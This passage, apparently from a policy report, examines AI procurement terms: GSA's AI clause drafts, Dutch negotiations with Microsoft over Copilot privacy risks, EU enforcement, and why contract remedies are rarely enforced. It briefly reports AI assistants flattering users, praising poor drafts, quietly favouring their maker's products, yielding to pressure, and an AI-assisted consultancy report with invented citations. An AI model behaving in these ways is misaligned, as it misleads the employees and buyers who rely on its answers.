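A small employer will rarely get all of this alone. The GovAI Coalition's members could jointly appoint an auditor for a product that many of them use, so the vendor would provide access but not choose the auditor. The developer would still have to consent, but every member would have a record of any refusal.

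## Whether vendors accept the terms

Disclosure, testing and audit rights depend on the vendor's consent, and often on the developer's. Companies rarely explain publicly why they rejected a customer's terms, but two negotiations took place largely in public. GSA published successive drafts of its AI clause and invited companies to object. Dutch public bodies published their assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot and pressed Microsoft to reduce the risks they had found.

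### The GSA clause from March to October 2026

GSA released its first draft on 6 March, soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". It planned to add the clause to its catalogue of contracts within weeks. Companies objected strongly. According to Jenner & Block, GSA postponed the change and gave them until 3 April to comment. GSA published a rewritten draft on 17 June, held a listening session in July and received more than 75 written comments by August. It issued the final version at the end of September. Because it did so as a deviation from its regulations, companies will have another chance to comment when formal rulemaking begins.

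The table traces the terms that changed most. The October entries come from reports by Will and from *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

| Term | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the work defined in the contract or order | No reported return to the March wording |
| Refusals | The system may not refuse because of a company's discretionary policies | Dropped | No reported return |
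| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | A duty to ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for it |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts"; the draft names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma | A duty to ensure it; no dogma named | Duty mostly gone; agencies may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must use American models as far as possible | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models |
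| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap in advance | Cap of 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| AI inside office software | Clause applies | Exempt in common commercial products | Clause applies if AI is a material feature |
| AI that contractors use internally | Clause applies | Clause applies if the AI processes government data | Usually exempt |

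The licence and the ban on refusals were the most far-reaching terms in the March draft. Together they would have let an agency use an assistant for any lawful purpose, despite any company policy against it. But GSA added that the ban did not require a contractor to retrain the model or alter its weights. Many refusals come from training, so a contractor could have removed its filters, rewritten the system prompt and still delivered a model that refused some requests.

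Employees lost little when GSA dropped the ban, because it would have served the agency that employs them. Copilot's Workplace Harms filter, which discourages the assistant from judging staff, is arguably one of Microsoft's discretionary policies. Under the March wording, an agency that wanted to rank its staff based on their messages could have argued that Microsoft had to stop the filter from blocking the request. Employees would have had no similar right to insist that the assistant answer a question about a grievance.

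In June, GSA limited the licence to the purposes of each contract and to the model's "commercially available features", according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. An agency would then get the assistant as the vendor sells it, including whatever policies the vendor applies to other customers. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence.

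GSA moved in the opposite direction on accuracy and neutrality. The March draft required only "commercial efforts", but in June GSA deleted those words, so a contractor could no longer excuse a biased answer by pointing to its provider's commercial practices. GSA also listed ways a company might introduce political judgments, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, reference material and system prompts. The software association BSA asked GSA to require no more than commercially reasonable efforts. The October wording is "reasonable efforts", which is close to the March standard.

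The accuracy duty survived, and it is the more useful of the two for an employee who needs the assistant to correct a wrong figure. The June list of methods is also worth keeping, because a private buyer could copy it into a ban on commercial steering, so that a vendor could not favour its own products through training data, fine-tuning or the system prompt.

Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that the final text still requires contractors to supply documents and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA removed the list of those principles. An agency could refer to the two principles defined in White House memorandum M-26-04, but naming them in the order would be safer.

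### What each side gained

The cap on decommissioning costs is the contractors' clearest financial gain. If an agency ends a $400,000 order for cause and spends $150,000 on removing the assistant and moving its records elsewhere, the contractor's liability is capped at $100,000 and the agency pays the other $50,000. Under the March terms, the contractor would have owed the full $150,000, provided the costs were reasonable and the breach concerned the unbiased AI principles. Crowell & Moring reported that the June draft also required the government to give written notice and a chance to correct the fault before terminating for cause.

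The June draft also gave contractors more time to name the models and the companies responsible for them. They had up to 120 days from the start of work, instead of the 30 days in the March draft, unless the contract set an earlier date. Staff could therefore use an assistant for four months before the agency knew which model was behind it. An agency can avoid this by setting an earlier date in the contract, preferably one before the award.

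Between June and October, the government gained the right to suspend without connecting the suspension to a performance problem, and the clause was broadened to cover more office software. The broader coverage is even more useful for workplace assistants, because under the June exemption a vendor could have argued that an assistant built into a word processor fell outside the clause.

Agencies also lost some freedom to bargain. The March draft let an agency and a contractor agree, in an individual order, on different terms for the licence, data handling, privacy controls, exports and notice of changes, but not for accuracy, testing or suspension. The June draft dropped this provision and required the contracting officer's written authorization for any adjustment. This protects agencies from vendors that press for concessions in one order after another, but makes a general clause harder to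 adapt to an unusual product.

### Objections from industry and from critics

Many objections centred on control over the model. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, whose software platform can run other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir argued that GSA lacked the authority to make such a rule for the whole government, and that no platform provider could answer for every aspect of how a third party's "probabilistic AI system" behaves. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that contractors running another company's model could not guarantee the model's neutrality or stop the provider's staff from reviewing content.

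Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may not know that a government contractor is using their model, and they have no contract that would pass the contractor's obligations on to them. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a July letter urging protection of open-weight models. PSC also called the flowdown duties unworkable for these models' developers and asked for a phased timetable.

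Both objections rest on real limits. A company that rents a model cannot retrain it, and a developer cannot recall every copy of a model it has published. But a reseller chooses its supplier and can prefer one that answers questions and accepts tests. GSA's final wording on vetting subcontractors reflects fairly well what vendors can and cannot control.

Some companies warned that they might seek government work outside GSA's contracts. This threat matters to GSA, which wants agencies to use its catalogue, but vendors that did so would still face some of the same demands. M-26-04 applies to agencies' purchases of language models whichever contract they use, so another agency would still have to ask about accuracy and neutrality.

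Civil society groups as well as vendors opposed the neutrality wording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups objected to it in a joint letter. Jessica Tillipman, who specializes in procurement law at George Washington University, greeted its removal with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left an administration with a political agenda less room to stretch the wording, though it could still do so.

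GSA's retreat on neutrality is poor evidence that vendors can defeat any term they dislike, because companies and their critics both thought the neutrality term would let officials punish answers that those officials disagreed with. A ban on undisclosed product promotion would probably divide the two groups, since vendors might have a financial reason to oppose it and civil society groups would have little reason to. The licence and the ban on refusals are better evidence of vendors' influence. Jenner & Block had counted both among the most significant practical concerns for contractors, and GSA removed them after a single round of comments.

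Comments are also weaker evidence than signatures, because a company may call a term unworkable in August and accept it in November, when the alternative is losing sales. GSA scheduled an update for 6 November that would bring the clause into its catalogue, and the number of companies that declined the clause would be a better measure of acceptance. Initial reactions were mixed. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but said several areas could still hamper technology companies, and Microsoft declined to comment.

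### The Dutch talks over Office data

The Dutch negotiation concerned one vendor instead of a whole industry, and it built on earlier talks about Microsoft Office. The Dutch central government deals with Microsoft through Strategic Vendor Management (SLM), a team in the Ministry of Justice. On 7 November 2018, SLM published a DPIA of the diagnostic data that Office collected. Diagnostic data, or telemetry, are records that a program sends its maker about how it runs and how people use it.

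The assessors concluded that Office did not meet all the requirements of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. According to Rijksoverheid's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft* (2019), a government memo on the talks, SLM and Microsoft had already agreed on an improvement plan in which Microsoft committed to modifying its products before the assessment appeared. SLM could therefore disclose the problem together with a plan to fix it, and Microsoft had a reason to cooperate before the news became public.

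In 2019 Microsoft gave Office customers new settings to limit diagnostic data. That November it announced that it would offer all its commercial customers worldwide the contract terms it had developed with the Dutch ministry. A small company in another country could then get terms it would never have obtained alone.

This is one of the clearest examples of a public buyer's standard spreading to other customers, though this standard was easy to spread. Microsoft could write a privacy setting once and ship it to everybody in the same software, and it would have been awkward to deny the setting to French or German customers, who live under the same law as the Dutch.

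### The Copilot assessment of December 2024

In December 2024, SLM and the education cooperative SURF published an assessment of Copilot that used the same method. It covered the paid version that can search an organization's own documents. SURF's document was 213 pages long and listed four high risks and seven smaller ones, according to Computable, a Dutch trade publication.

The high risks concerned inaccurate or incomplete personal data in Copilot's answers, how long Microsoft kept usage records, people's access to the data held about them, and poor documentation of the data Copilot sends to Microsoft. Inaccurate data could mean, for example, a meeting summary that attributes a mistake to the wrong colleague.

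SURF advised schools and universities not to use Copilot for now, according to VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024). It offered to withdraw this advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against all four high risks. For central government, SLM Rijk's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) listed conditions for organizations to weigh. These included organizing enough internal supervision, avoiding uses that the EU AI Act bans or classes as high-risk, and avoiding any use aimed at processing personal data.

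Some of the risk came from the customers. IBD (2025), a note for Dutch municipalities, warned that many organizations fail to restrict access to documents on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. Copilot can then find a sensitive file that nobody would have come across by browsing. A vendor's promise cannot solve this, because the municipality has to correct its own permissions.

The "high" rating has legal consequences. Under the GDPR, an organization that finds a high risk it cannot reduce must consult the data protection authority before processing the data. A public body that ignored a published warning from SLM or SURF would also have had trouble justifying that decision later. Microsoft therefore needed the rating to change if it wanted to sell Copilot widely to Dutch government and education.

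### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft answered SLM with a letter of commitments that set a deadline of 4 April 2025. Aleš Holeček, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, signed the letter and said that in return the company hoped SLM would be able to "advise positively" on Copilot and expected it to amend the assessment to reflect that the concerns had been addressed.

| Subject | Microsoft's commitment | Rating by September 2025 |
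|---|---|---|
| Retention | Introduce a policy of keeping personal data in diagnostic records for at most 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal purposes | Medium |
| Access requests | Work with SLM to understand its needs, evaluate options for a better format and provide a reading guide | Low |
| Documentation | Provide more detailed categories of the data, with their purposes, controls and usual retention periods | Low |
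| Accuracy | Discuss support for an industry-wide standard on responsible AI; investigate ways for customers to assess the filters and the accuracy of answers; provide insight into Microsoft's privacy principle | Medium |

Some of the commitments are much firmer than others. SLM could check in April whether an 18-month policy existed and whether a reading guide had arrived. On accuracy, Microsoft promised only to hold a discussion, look into some options and explain a principle, so it could keep its word without making Copilot's answers any more accurate. The idea of an industry-wide standard also moved the subject away from the product SLM wanted to buy.

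Microsoft could have made a firmer promise on accuracy. For example, it could have agreed to run Copilot on 1,000 sample meetings that SLM chose, publish the share of summaries that attributed a statement to the wrong person, and reduce that share by an agreed amount within a year. The parties would have argued over the sample and the target, but afterwards both would have known whether Microsoft had met the target.

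De Ranitz's *Microsoft Update*, a progress report from Microsoft's Dutch public sector business, says that the company met its commitments before the deadline and that the changes benefit all commercial customers. On accuracy, the first claim is easy to accept because the letter required so little. The second fits the pattern of the Office talks, since a general retention policy also covers customers who never asked for it.

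### From four high risks to two medium ones

SURF announced the result of a new assessment on 11 September 2025, after further talks between Microsoft, SURF and SLM, according to PPC Land. The assessment still listed eleven risks, but two were now rated medium and nine low. The risks over access requests and documentation had fallen from high to low, while those over accuracy and retention had fallen only to medium.

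Privacy Company, which carried out the assessment, called the outcome "amber lights". It found that Microsoft's measures on the two medium risks were either insufficient or could not yet be verified. SURF planned another evaluation after about six months and warned that it might raise the ratings back to high if Microsoft did too little.

The low ratings also depended on the customers. Schools and universities had to write clear policies on generative AI, follow recommended privacy settings, block Copilot's access to the Bing search engine and monitor the quality of the work people produced with it. Privacy Company warned that the other risks would not be low without these measures. The fall from four high risks to none therefore reflects both Microsoft's changes and the measures SURF's members agreed to take.

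Microsoft's firmest promise in the letter was on retention, where SLM obtained an 18-month limit. Under this limit, Microsoft may keep a usage record created in January 2026 until July 2027. The limit did not remove the concern about retention, because Privacy Company considered 18 months excessive even for records from which Microsoft had removed direct identifiers.

SLM and SURF reassessed Copilot again in May 2026. According to Microsoft's Kimmijser, they did not change their recommendation and still rated the same two risks as medium. Microsoft maintained that its retention period complied with the GDPR. On accuracy, it replied that users should review Copilot's answers because Copilot supports them and does not make decisions for them. It added that organizations must make sure their staff understand this.

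That reply is reasonable advice, but it makes the employee responsible for catching Copilot's mistakes. A manager who asks for a summary because they don't have time to read 40 messages is unlikely to read all 40 to check it. Someone wrongly described in the summary may never see it.

Kimmijser's account also comes from the vendor, and its emphasis differs from Privacy Company's. Microsoft presented the outcome as support for responsible use of Copilot in the public sector. In September, SURF had drawn a more cautious conclusion from the same two medium risks and advised institutions to exercise restraint.

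### The European Commission's contract with Microsoft

A regulator can also force a buyer to renegotiate. In May 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, opened an investigation into the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365. In March 2024 it decided that the Commission had broken the data protection rules for EU institutions. The Commission's agreement with Microsoft did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft would collect or for what purposes, and the Commission had not ensured adequate protection for data that left the European Economic Area.

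The EDPS gave the Commission until 9 December 2024 to correct these faults. From that date, the Commission also had to suspend data flows to Microsoft and its suppliers in countries whose data protection the EU did not recognize as adequate. The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, but they also changed their arrangements, and the EDPS closed its enforcement case in July 2025. By then the contract defined the purposes of processing more tightly, and the Commission had restricted transfers abroad and limited when Microsoft could disclose data to foreign authorities.

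The order bound only the Commission, Microsoft's customer. But it also put pressure on Microsoft, because the Commission might have had to stop using parts of the product if Microsoft had refused to change the terms. The EDPS also urged other EU institutions that used Microsoft 365 to assess their own arrangements and adopt similar measures.

This case concerned data handling across the whole Microsoft 365 suite, not how an AI assistant answers its users.

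### Concessions on data and on behaviour

In the European negotiations, Microsoft made several concessions about data. It limited and documented diagnostic data, set a retention period, made the results of access requests easier to read, and accepted narrower purposes for using data in the Commission's contract. Microsoft could apply most of these changes to every customer without altering how any product performed its main task.

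Microsoft conceded much less about the assistant's behaviour. The Workplace Harms filter restricts what Copilot may conclude about employees, but it resulted from talks with works councils, and Microsoft did not mention it in its letter to SLM. In September 2025, SURF was also waiting for improvements to Copilot's user interface that Microsoft had announced. Filters and interface changes do not change the model itself, and Microsoft did not promise in its letter to change how the model is trained.

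Buyers did not get full control over the filters. Microsoft could have kept the filters on for staff and still met part of the buyers' concern by letting them compare filtered and unfiltered answers in a test environment. That would have shown them what the filters removed.

GSA's experience was similar. The June draft kept the government's ownership of its data, the limits on human access to that data, and the ban on using it to train models for others or to guide a contractor's marketing. Vendors of business products already commonly promise not to train on customers' data, so they had less to lose from accepting such terms. Most of the provisions that GSA weakened or removed governed what the assistant must answer and what views it may express.

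One exception is the October duty to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" models for accuracy, which reaches further into development than anything in Microsoft's letter. However, developers already have commercial reasons to make their models accurate, so this duty may require little that they wouldn't do anyway.

### Buying power and data protection law

Both the GDPR and buying power contributed to the Dutch results. Every employer in the EU can rely on the same GDPR, but a company with 50 Copilot licences could hardly expect a letter of commitments from a Microsoft chief technology officer. SLM and SURF could, because their advice affected purchases across central government, schools and universities. They could also afford specialists to examine the product. Individual American cities, which often struggled to get basic answers from vendors, had neither that influence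 nor the money for specialists.

The law did more to determine which subjects the letter covered. All four headings in Microsoft's letter correspond to GDPR duties: to keep personal data no longer than necessary, let people see their data, explain how the organization uses it, and keep it accurate. No heading covers flattery, engagement optimization or favouritism towards Microsoft's products, and the GDPR has no specific rule on these. SLM would have had to raise them simply as a customer's requests.

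A legal duty also made the threat not to buy more credible. Vendors know that an organization may complain about the terms and then sign them anyway if its staff like the product. SLM and SURF could point to rules that their members had to follow whether or not they liked Copilot.

But citing a law was not enough to secure a concession. Accuracy and storage limitation are both GDPR principles, yet Microsoft promised far less about accuracy, probably because a company can delete old records on schedule, while no developer knows how to guarantee that a language model will never misdescribe a person. The GDPR also doesn't specify how many months data may be kept, which left room to argue over retention. More than a year after the deadline, Microsoft and the Dutch assessors still disagreed about the 18-month retention period.

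GSA had enormous buying power, but its vendors were not bound by a law comparable to European data protection law, which applies to a vendor's processing for every customer in the EU. The executive order on unbiased AI tells agencies what to buy, so a vendor can avoid the requirement by not selling to them. This difference may help explain why GSA made concessions on neutrality while SLM and SURF kept two risks open for well over a year. The comparison is rough, though, because GSA was also writing terms for hundreds of products at once, and many people outside industry thought its neutrality wording was a bad idea.

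Timing seems to have mattered too. Microsoft made its main commitments while SURF was advising against Copilot, and two of the four high risks fell to low within nine months. After SURF dropped its outright warning, the other two risks did not change between September 2025 and May 2026. They may have been the hardest to fix, but Microsoft also had less to gain from fixing them, since organizations could already buy Copilot with SURF's qualified approval. A buyer in SURF's position could instead approve a product for a fixed period and let the approval lapse unless the vendor has met a measurable target on each remaining risk.

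## Whether the clauses are enforced

A contract term protects employees only if the buyer enforces it when the vendor breaks it. No government is publicly known to have enforced such a term over how an AI system behaves, whether by demanding an audit, or by withholding payment or ending a contract because a model was biased or inaccurate.

The search behind that count of zero was narrow. It covered the American memorandum and clauses, law firms' alerts, press reports and two reviews by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. One news search for an invoked clause also found nothing. The search did not cover contract files, agencies' letters to vendors or court dockets, where a first case might well appear. Frequent enforcement would probably have left some sign in the sources searched, but a quiet dispute might not have.

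### What a buyer can do after a breach

Memorandum M-26-04 tells agencies to label its requirements as material to eligibility and payment. Without such a label, a court decides for itself how serious a breach was, and that can take years. In 2009 Indiana cancelled a $1.3 billion contract with IBM to automate much of the state's welfare administration. A trial judge ruled in 2012 that IBM's failures were not a material breach. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2016 that they were, and in 2017 another judge awarded Indiana about $78 million after subtracting what the state owed IBM.

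The label settles only part of such an argument. Vought connected it to cases where the agency has identified a violation and the vendor "refuses to take corrective action". Suppose an agency reports ten reviews in which the assistant praised poor drafts. A vendor that adjusts the system prompt until the assistant reviews those ten drafts correctly has taken corrective action, even if the assistant still flatters people elsewhere. The agency would have to find new examples and start again.

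The Energy Department's clause sets out the steps in more detail:

1. The department sends a written notice if it reasonably determines that the contractor has materially failed to comply.
2. The contractor must submit a corrective plan and carry it out within a specified period. It pays for any further testing or repeated work.
3. If the contractor fails to do so, the department may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend specific AI functions, record the failure in its performance evaluation of the contractor, or pursue other remedies, including termination.

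Suspending a single function suits a workplace assistant well, because a buyer could turn off software recommendations that favoured the vendor while staff kept using the assistant to summarize documents. A poor performance evaluation may worry a large vendor more than one withheld payment, because other agencies consult these evaluations when they choose contractors.

The department also advises its contracting officers to put minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in contract requirements. A missed threshold is much easier to prove than a failure to be "truth-seeking". But the clause does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

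The GSA clause has a faster remedy, since the government can suspend use at any time. Suspension stops the harm, but it does not return any money, and employees lose the assistant. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must also report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours. These reports could give agencies their first evidence of a breach, although the contractor first decides whether a violation is material.

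It has become harder for an agency to terminate a contract over biased answers. The March draft, described in Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), let the government suspend an AI system or terminate the contract for cause if the system failed the unbiased AI principles. The October clause mostly drops those principles, so an agency would now have to show that the contractor did not make reasonable efforts, or rely on another duty.

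The most expensive remedy comes from the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government. Baker Botts warned that the phrase "material to contract eligibility and payment" could make the Act apply to AI terms, with triple damages and a penalty for every non-compliant invoice.

Suppose an agency pays $360,000 a year for an assistant, billed in 12 monthly invoices. If a court found the service worthless because of a knowing violation, triple damages would be $1.08 million. Penalties of about $14,000 per invoice, near the bottom of the range in 2025, would add $168,000. If the court put the government's loss at only a tenth of the price, the total would fall to $276,000.

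The government would need to prove that the contractor knew of the violation, deliberately ignored it or was reckless about it. It would also need to prove that the violation was material. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court treated labeling a requirement a condition of payment as relevant to materiality but not decisive. It added that when the government keeps paying in full despite knowing of a violation, this is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that tolerates a known fault therefore weakens any later case over it.

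The remedies also differ in how likely the public is to hear of them.

| Remedy | What the agency needs first | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan | A written notice of the failure | Usually nothing |
| Withheld payment | A failure that the contractor has not corrected | Usually nothing, unless the contractor appeals |
| Poor performance rating | A documented evaluation | Nothing; the ratings are confidential |
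| Suspension of use | Under the GSA clause, no breach at all | Nothing official, though staff would notice |
| Termination for default | A serious breach, usually after a chance to correct it | An entry in a public federal database, and a published decision if the contractor appeals |
| False Claims Act suit | A knowing and material falsehood | Nothing at first if a whistleblower sues, because the case starts under seal |

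### Contracts that cost a dollar or less

Several of these remedies depend on the price, and some of the best-known federal AI contracts cost almost nothing. Hickok reported that xAI agreed in September 2025 to provide Grok to the government for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. OpenAI's contract cost $1 and ran until August 2026.

Withholding 42 cents would not persuade any company to change a model. Triple damages would be $1.26, although the penalty for each false claim would still apply. If an agency added the GSA clause to such an order, the cap on decommissioning costs would limit what the contractor owed to about ten cents.

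Vendors presumably accept such prices because they want federal employees to become regular users and agencies to pay more later. Suspension and a poor performance rating threaten both aims, so they are the remedies most likely to matter under these contracts. A private employer on a free trial likewise has no fee to withhold, but it can still decline to buy.

### Grok and Claude

The closest thing to a test of the federal rules is a complaint about Grok. A coalition of civil society groups, including Hickok's organization, warned the White House budget office that buying or using Grok violated the executive order behind M-26-04. The coalition cited answers in which Grok promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, had told a Senate subcommittee that the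 repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model "are pretty harsh".

According to Hickok, the administration had not imposed any consequences by 25 March 2026. Grok was still available on GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform that more than 3 million military and civilian staff can use. Regulators elsewhere had moved faster, opening an investigation of the company behind Grok in Europe and removing Grok from the market in parts of Asia.

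Hickok was a party to the complaint, and she wrote only two weeks after the deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. xAI's contract also predated M-26-04. Agencies had to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them, so there may have been no clause for xAI to break. The episode is reasonable evidence that the government was reluctant to act, but it did not test the new terms.

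The government treated Anthropic very differently. After a dispute over whether it could use the company's technology for "all lawful purposes", the government ordered agencies to stop using it, according to Burr & Forman. The federal appeals court in Washington later upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* explains that the ruling depended on a broad reading of a supply-chain security law. The government did not need to show that Claude had given biased or inaccurate answers.

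The dispute was about limits the vendor wanted to place on its customer, so the government was not enforcing the user's interest. Still, the episode shows that the government can drop a leading model when it wants to. Dependence on vendors therefore does not fully explain its inaction on Grok.

### What federal auditors found

GAO has not measured how well agencies comply with M-26-04, and the search found no inspector general's report on it. The closest study is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 purchases at four agencies and 44 related contracts and agreements. The agencies signed these between September 2018 and February 2025, before the current White House rules existed. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they do not represent federal buying as a whole, but they do show why an agency may be unable to enforce any requirements.

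The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help local communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. Awarding a new contract would have taken too long, so the agency used an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. Officials told GAO that they could not require the vendor to do testing after the award. Before the work began, the agency had therefore given up much of its chance of proving a fault.

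GSA acquired a chatbot it had set no requirement for when the vendor of its software for tracking building maintenance offered one as an extra. GAO warned that when agencies acquire AI this way without AI terms, they run a greater risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability. Vendors have added many assistants to office software in the same way, and a buyer with no agreed standard will find it hard to prove a breach.

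All five agencies whose officials GAO interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, were short of expertise. Some officials said they needed specialists to set performance measures and judge vendors' work after the award. A team at the Department of Veterans Affairs had trouble deciding how to compare bids.

GAO's main finding was that the four agencies did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. The White House had told agencies to share such lessons in an online repository run by GSA. Officials at the four agencies, including GSA, said they were not prepared to do so because their policies did not require them to collect lessons. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed.

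An agency that found a testing clause useless, or used one successfully, therefore had no routine way of telling the others. For the same reason, the government would probably struggle to say how often agencies had invoked an AI clause. The Energy Department requires its offices to register their AI systems and update the entries every year, but its instructions do not mention recording breaches.

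Even basic lists of AI systems are incomplete. In May 2026 GAO found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published required information about its AI uses. Outsiders cannot check how an agency enforces its contracts if they do not know which systems it uses.

### Amsterdam, the EU, Canada and Britain

The European clauses have been available for longer, but neither Amsterdam nor the European Commission appears to have published a count of the contracts that contain its clauses, or an evaluation of whether suppliers comply. The Dutch talks over Copilot, the best-documented case of European pressure on an assistant's vendor, relied on data protection law and SURF's purchasing advice.

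Canada and Britain have rules that bind government departments directly, and outsiders can check compliance by counting what the departments publish. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. Before using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it for audits, investigations and court cases.

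In April 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario published a register of 303 automated tools that the Canadian government had used or tested. The government's website then listed fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of the tools did not need an assessment because they were pilots, predated the requirement or made no decisions about people, but the difference is still large enough to suggest that some departments did not comply.

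Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out how public bodies should describe the tools they use, including who supplied them. It became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. That November, *The Guardian* reported that no department had added a record since the standard became mandatory. Departments published a batch the following month, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. Press and parliamentary attention seems to have led departments to publish more records than the mandate did in its first nine months.

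Neither scheme penalizes vendors, and neither is a good guide to assistants that draft emails, which usually fall outside the scope of both. They are still relevant because they only require a department to describe its own systems, and a department that neglects this is unlikely to take on the harder job of investigating a supplier.

### Three earlier disputes

The oldest evidence suggests that agencies often lacked the records they needed to enforce anything. Brauneis and Goodman sent requests to 42 US agencies about tools for predictive policing, child welfare screening and teacher evaluation, among others. Their 2018 article identified three obstacles: agencies did not create suitable records about the algorithms, agencies did not insist that contractors disclose enough, and contractors claimed trade secrecy. Only the third is mainly the contractors' fault. An agency cannot prove that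 a model failed if it has no record of what the model was supposed to achieve.

In the Houston case, teachers enforced their rights without the help of the buyer, the school district. Their expert could not reproduce the algorithm's scores with the limited access that the vendor, SAS, allowed. In May 2017 a federal judge let their claim of unfair procedure proceed to trial and rejected their other claims. The district settled that October, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on the scores as long as nobody could independently verify them.

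The teachers relied on the US Constitution, which requires a public employer to follow fair procedures before taking away a job in which the employee has a protected interest. They had not sued SAS, and no contract term was at issue. SAS kept the algorithm secret, which blocked scrutiny but eventually left the district unable to use the scores. Employees of a private company have no such constitutional claim, so labour law or their employment contracts would have to provide the same protection.

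In a related Australian case, the government did get some money back. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps penalize jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed citations of nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee.

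The claim rested on the quality of the report, so the department did not have to invoke a special clause on AI. It had paid for sound professional work, and a report with false references fell short of that. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's main findings or recommendations, which may explain why Deloitte repaid only part of the fee.

The errors were also unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look for a book in a library catalogue. No such check exists for flattery, and an assistant's answers normally stay inside the organization, where no outside expert will read them. A buyer could still pay in instalments, as in the Deloitte case, because withholding the last part of a fee is much easier than recovering money already paid.

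### Why there are so few cases

The simplest explanation for the lack of enforcement under the newest American terms is that they have barely started, and it is too early to expect a termination. The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026, so by early December it had been in force for less than seven weeks. Will reported that contracting officers may, but need not, add it to existing contracts. Baker Botts noted that catalogue contractors had 60 days to accept the March terms or lose access. If the same period runs from the catalogue update planned for 6 November, some contractors have until 5 January 2027 to decide.

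Timing cannot explain everything, however, because the first EU clauses are more than three years old and the GovAI Coalition's templates came out in March 2024. The remaining explanations are that buyers don't use the clauses, that vendors obey them, or that the parties settle disputes in private.

The first explanation, that buyers don't use the clauses, has the most evidence. If it is right, buyers should sometimes know about a problem and do nothing. Johnson and colleagues found this in American cities, where many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. The FEMA officials could not require a test they wanted, and the government kept using Grok after a detailed public complaint.

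The second explanation is that the threat of penalties deters vendors from breaking the terms, so buyers have little to enforce. This is plausible for some duties. Suppose a vendor could earn $50,000 by breaking a term, and the penalty would be $1.25 million, roughly the larger total in the False Claims Act example. The violation stops being worthwhile once the chance of paying the penalty exceeds 4%. With the smaller total of $276,000, that chance would have to exceed 18%.

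Such odds are realistic if a vendor secretly trains a model on an agency's documents, since several of its engineers would know. The False Claims Act gives them a reason to report it, because a whistleblower who brings a successful case usually receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. A whistleblower could in theory also expose a false statement about what the training rewarded, which no outside test can settle. But an assistant may slightly favour its maker's products without anyone at the company having decided that it should, and the chance of a penalty is then close to zero.

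If vendors were obeying strict terms on candour and disclosure, their products and documents should also be better than they are. Most of the vendors that completed the GovAI FactSheet wrote little of substance about their training data, although some may not have had a contract that required more. The large models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested often gave in to pressure. Neither finding proves a breach, but together they make it unlikely that the record is thin because the faults have disappeared.

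A useful comparison is the New York City law that requires employers to commission bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. The city agency in charge received only two complaints in two years, mainly because few people were in a position to notice violations. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, as they reported in December 2025.

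Private settlement is the hardest explanation to test, because it would leave no public record. Minor disputes could certainly be settled this way. The Energy Department's procedure begins with a letter that need not be made public, and a vendor that fixes the fault may never reach a public step. Deloitte's refund would probably have attracted little attention if Rudge had not spoken publicly about the errors. Law360 suggested that the Anthropic ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Defense Department, which would keep more of them private.

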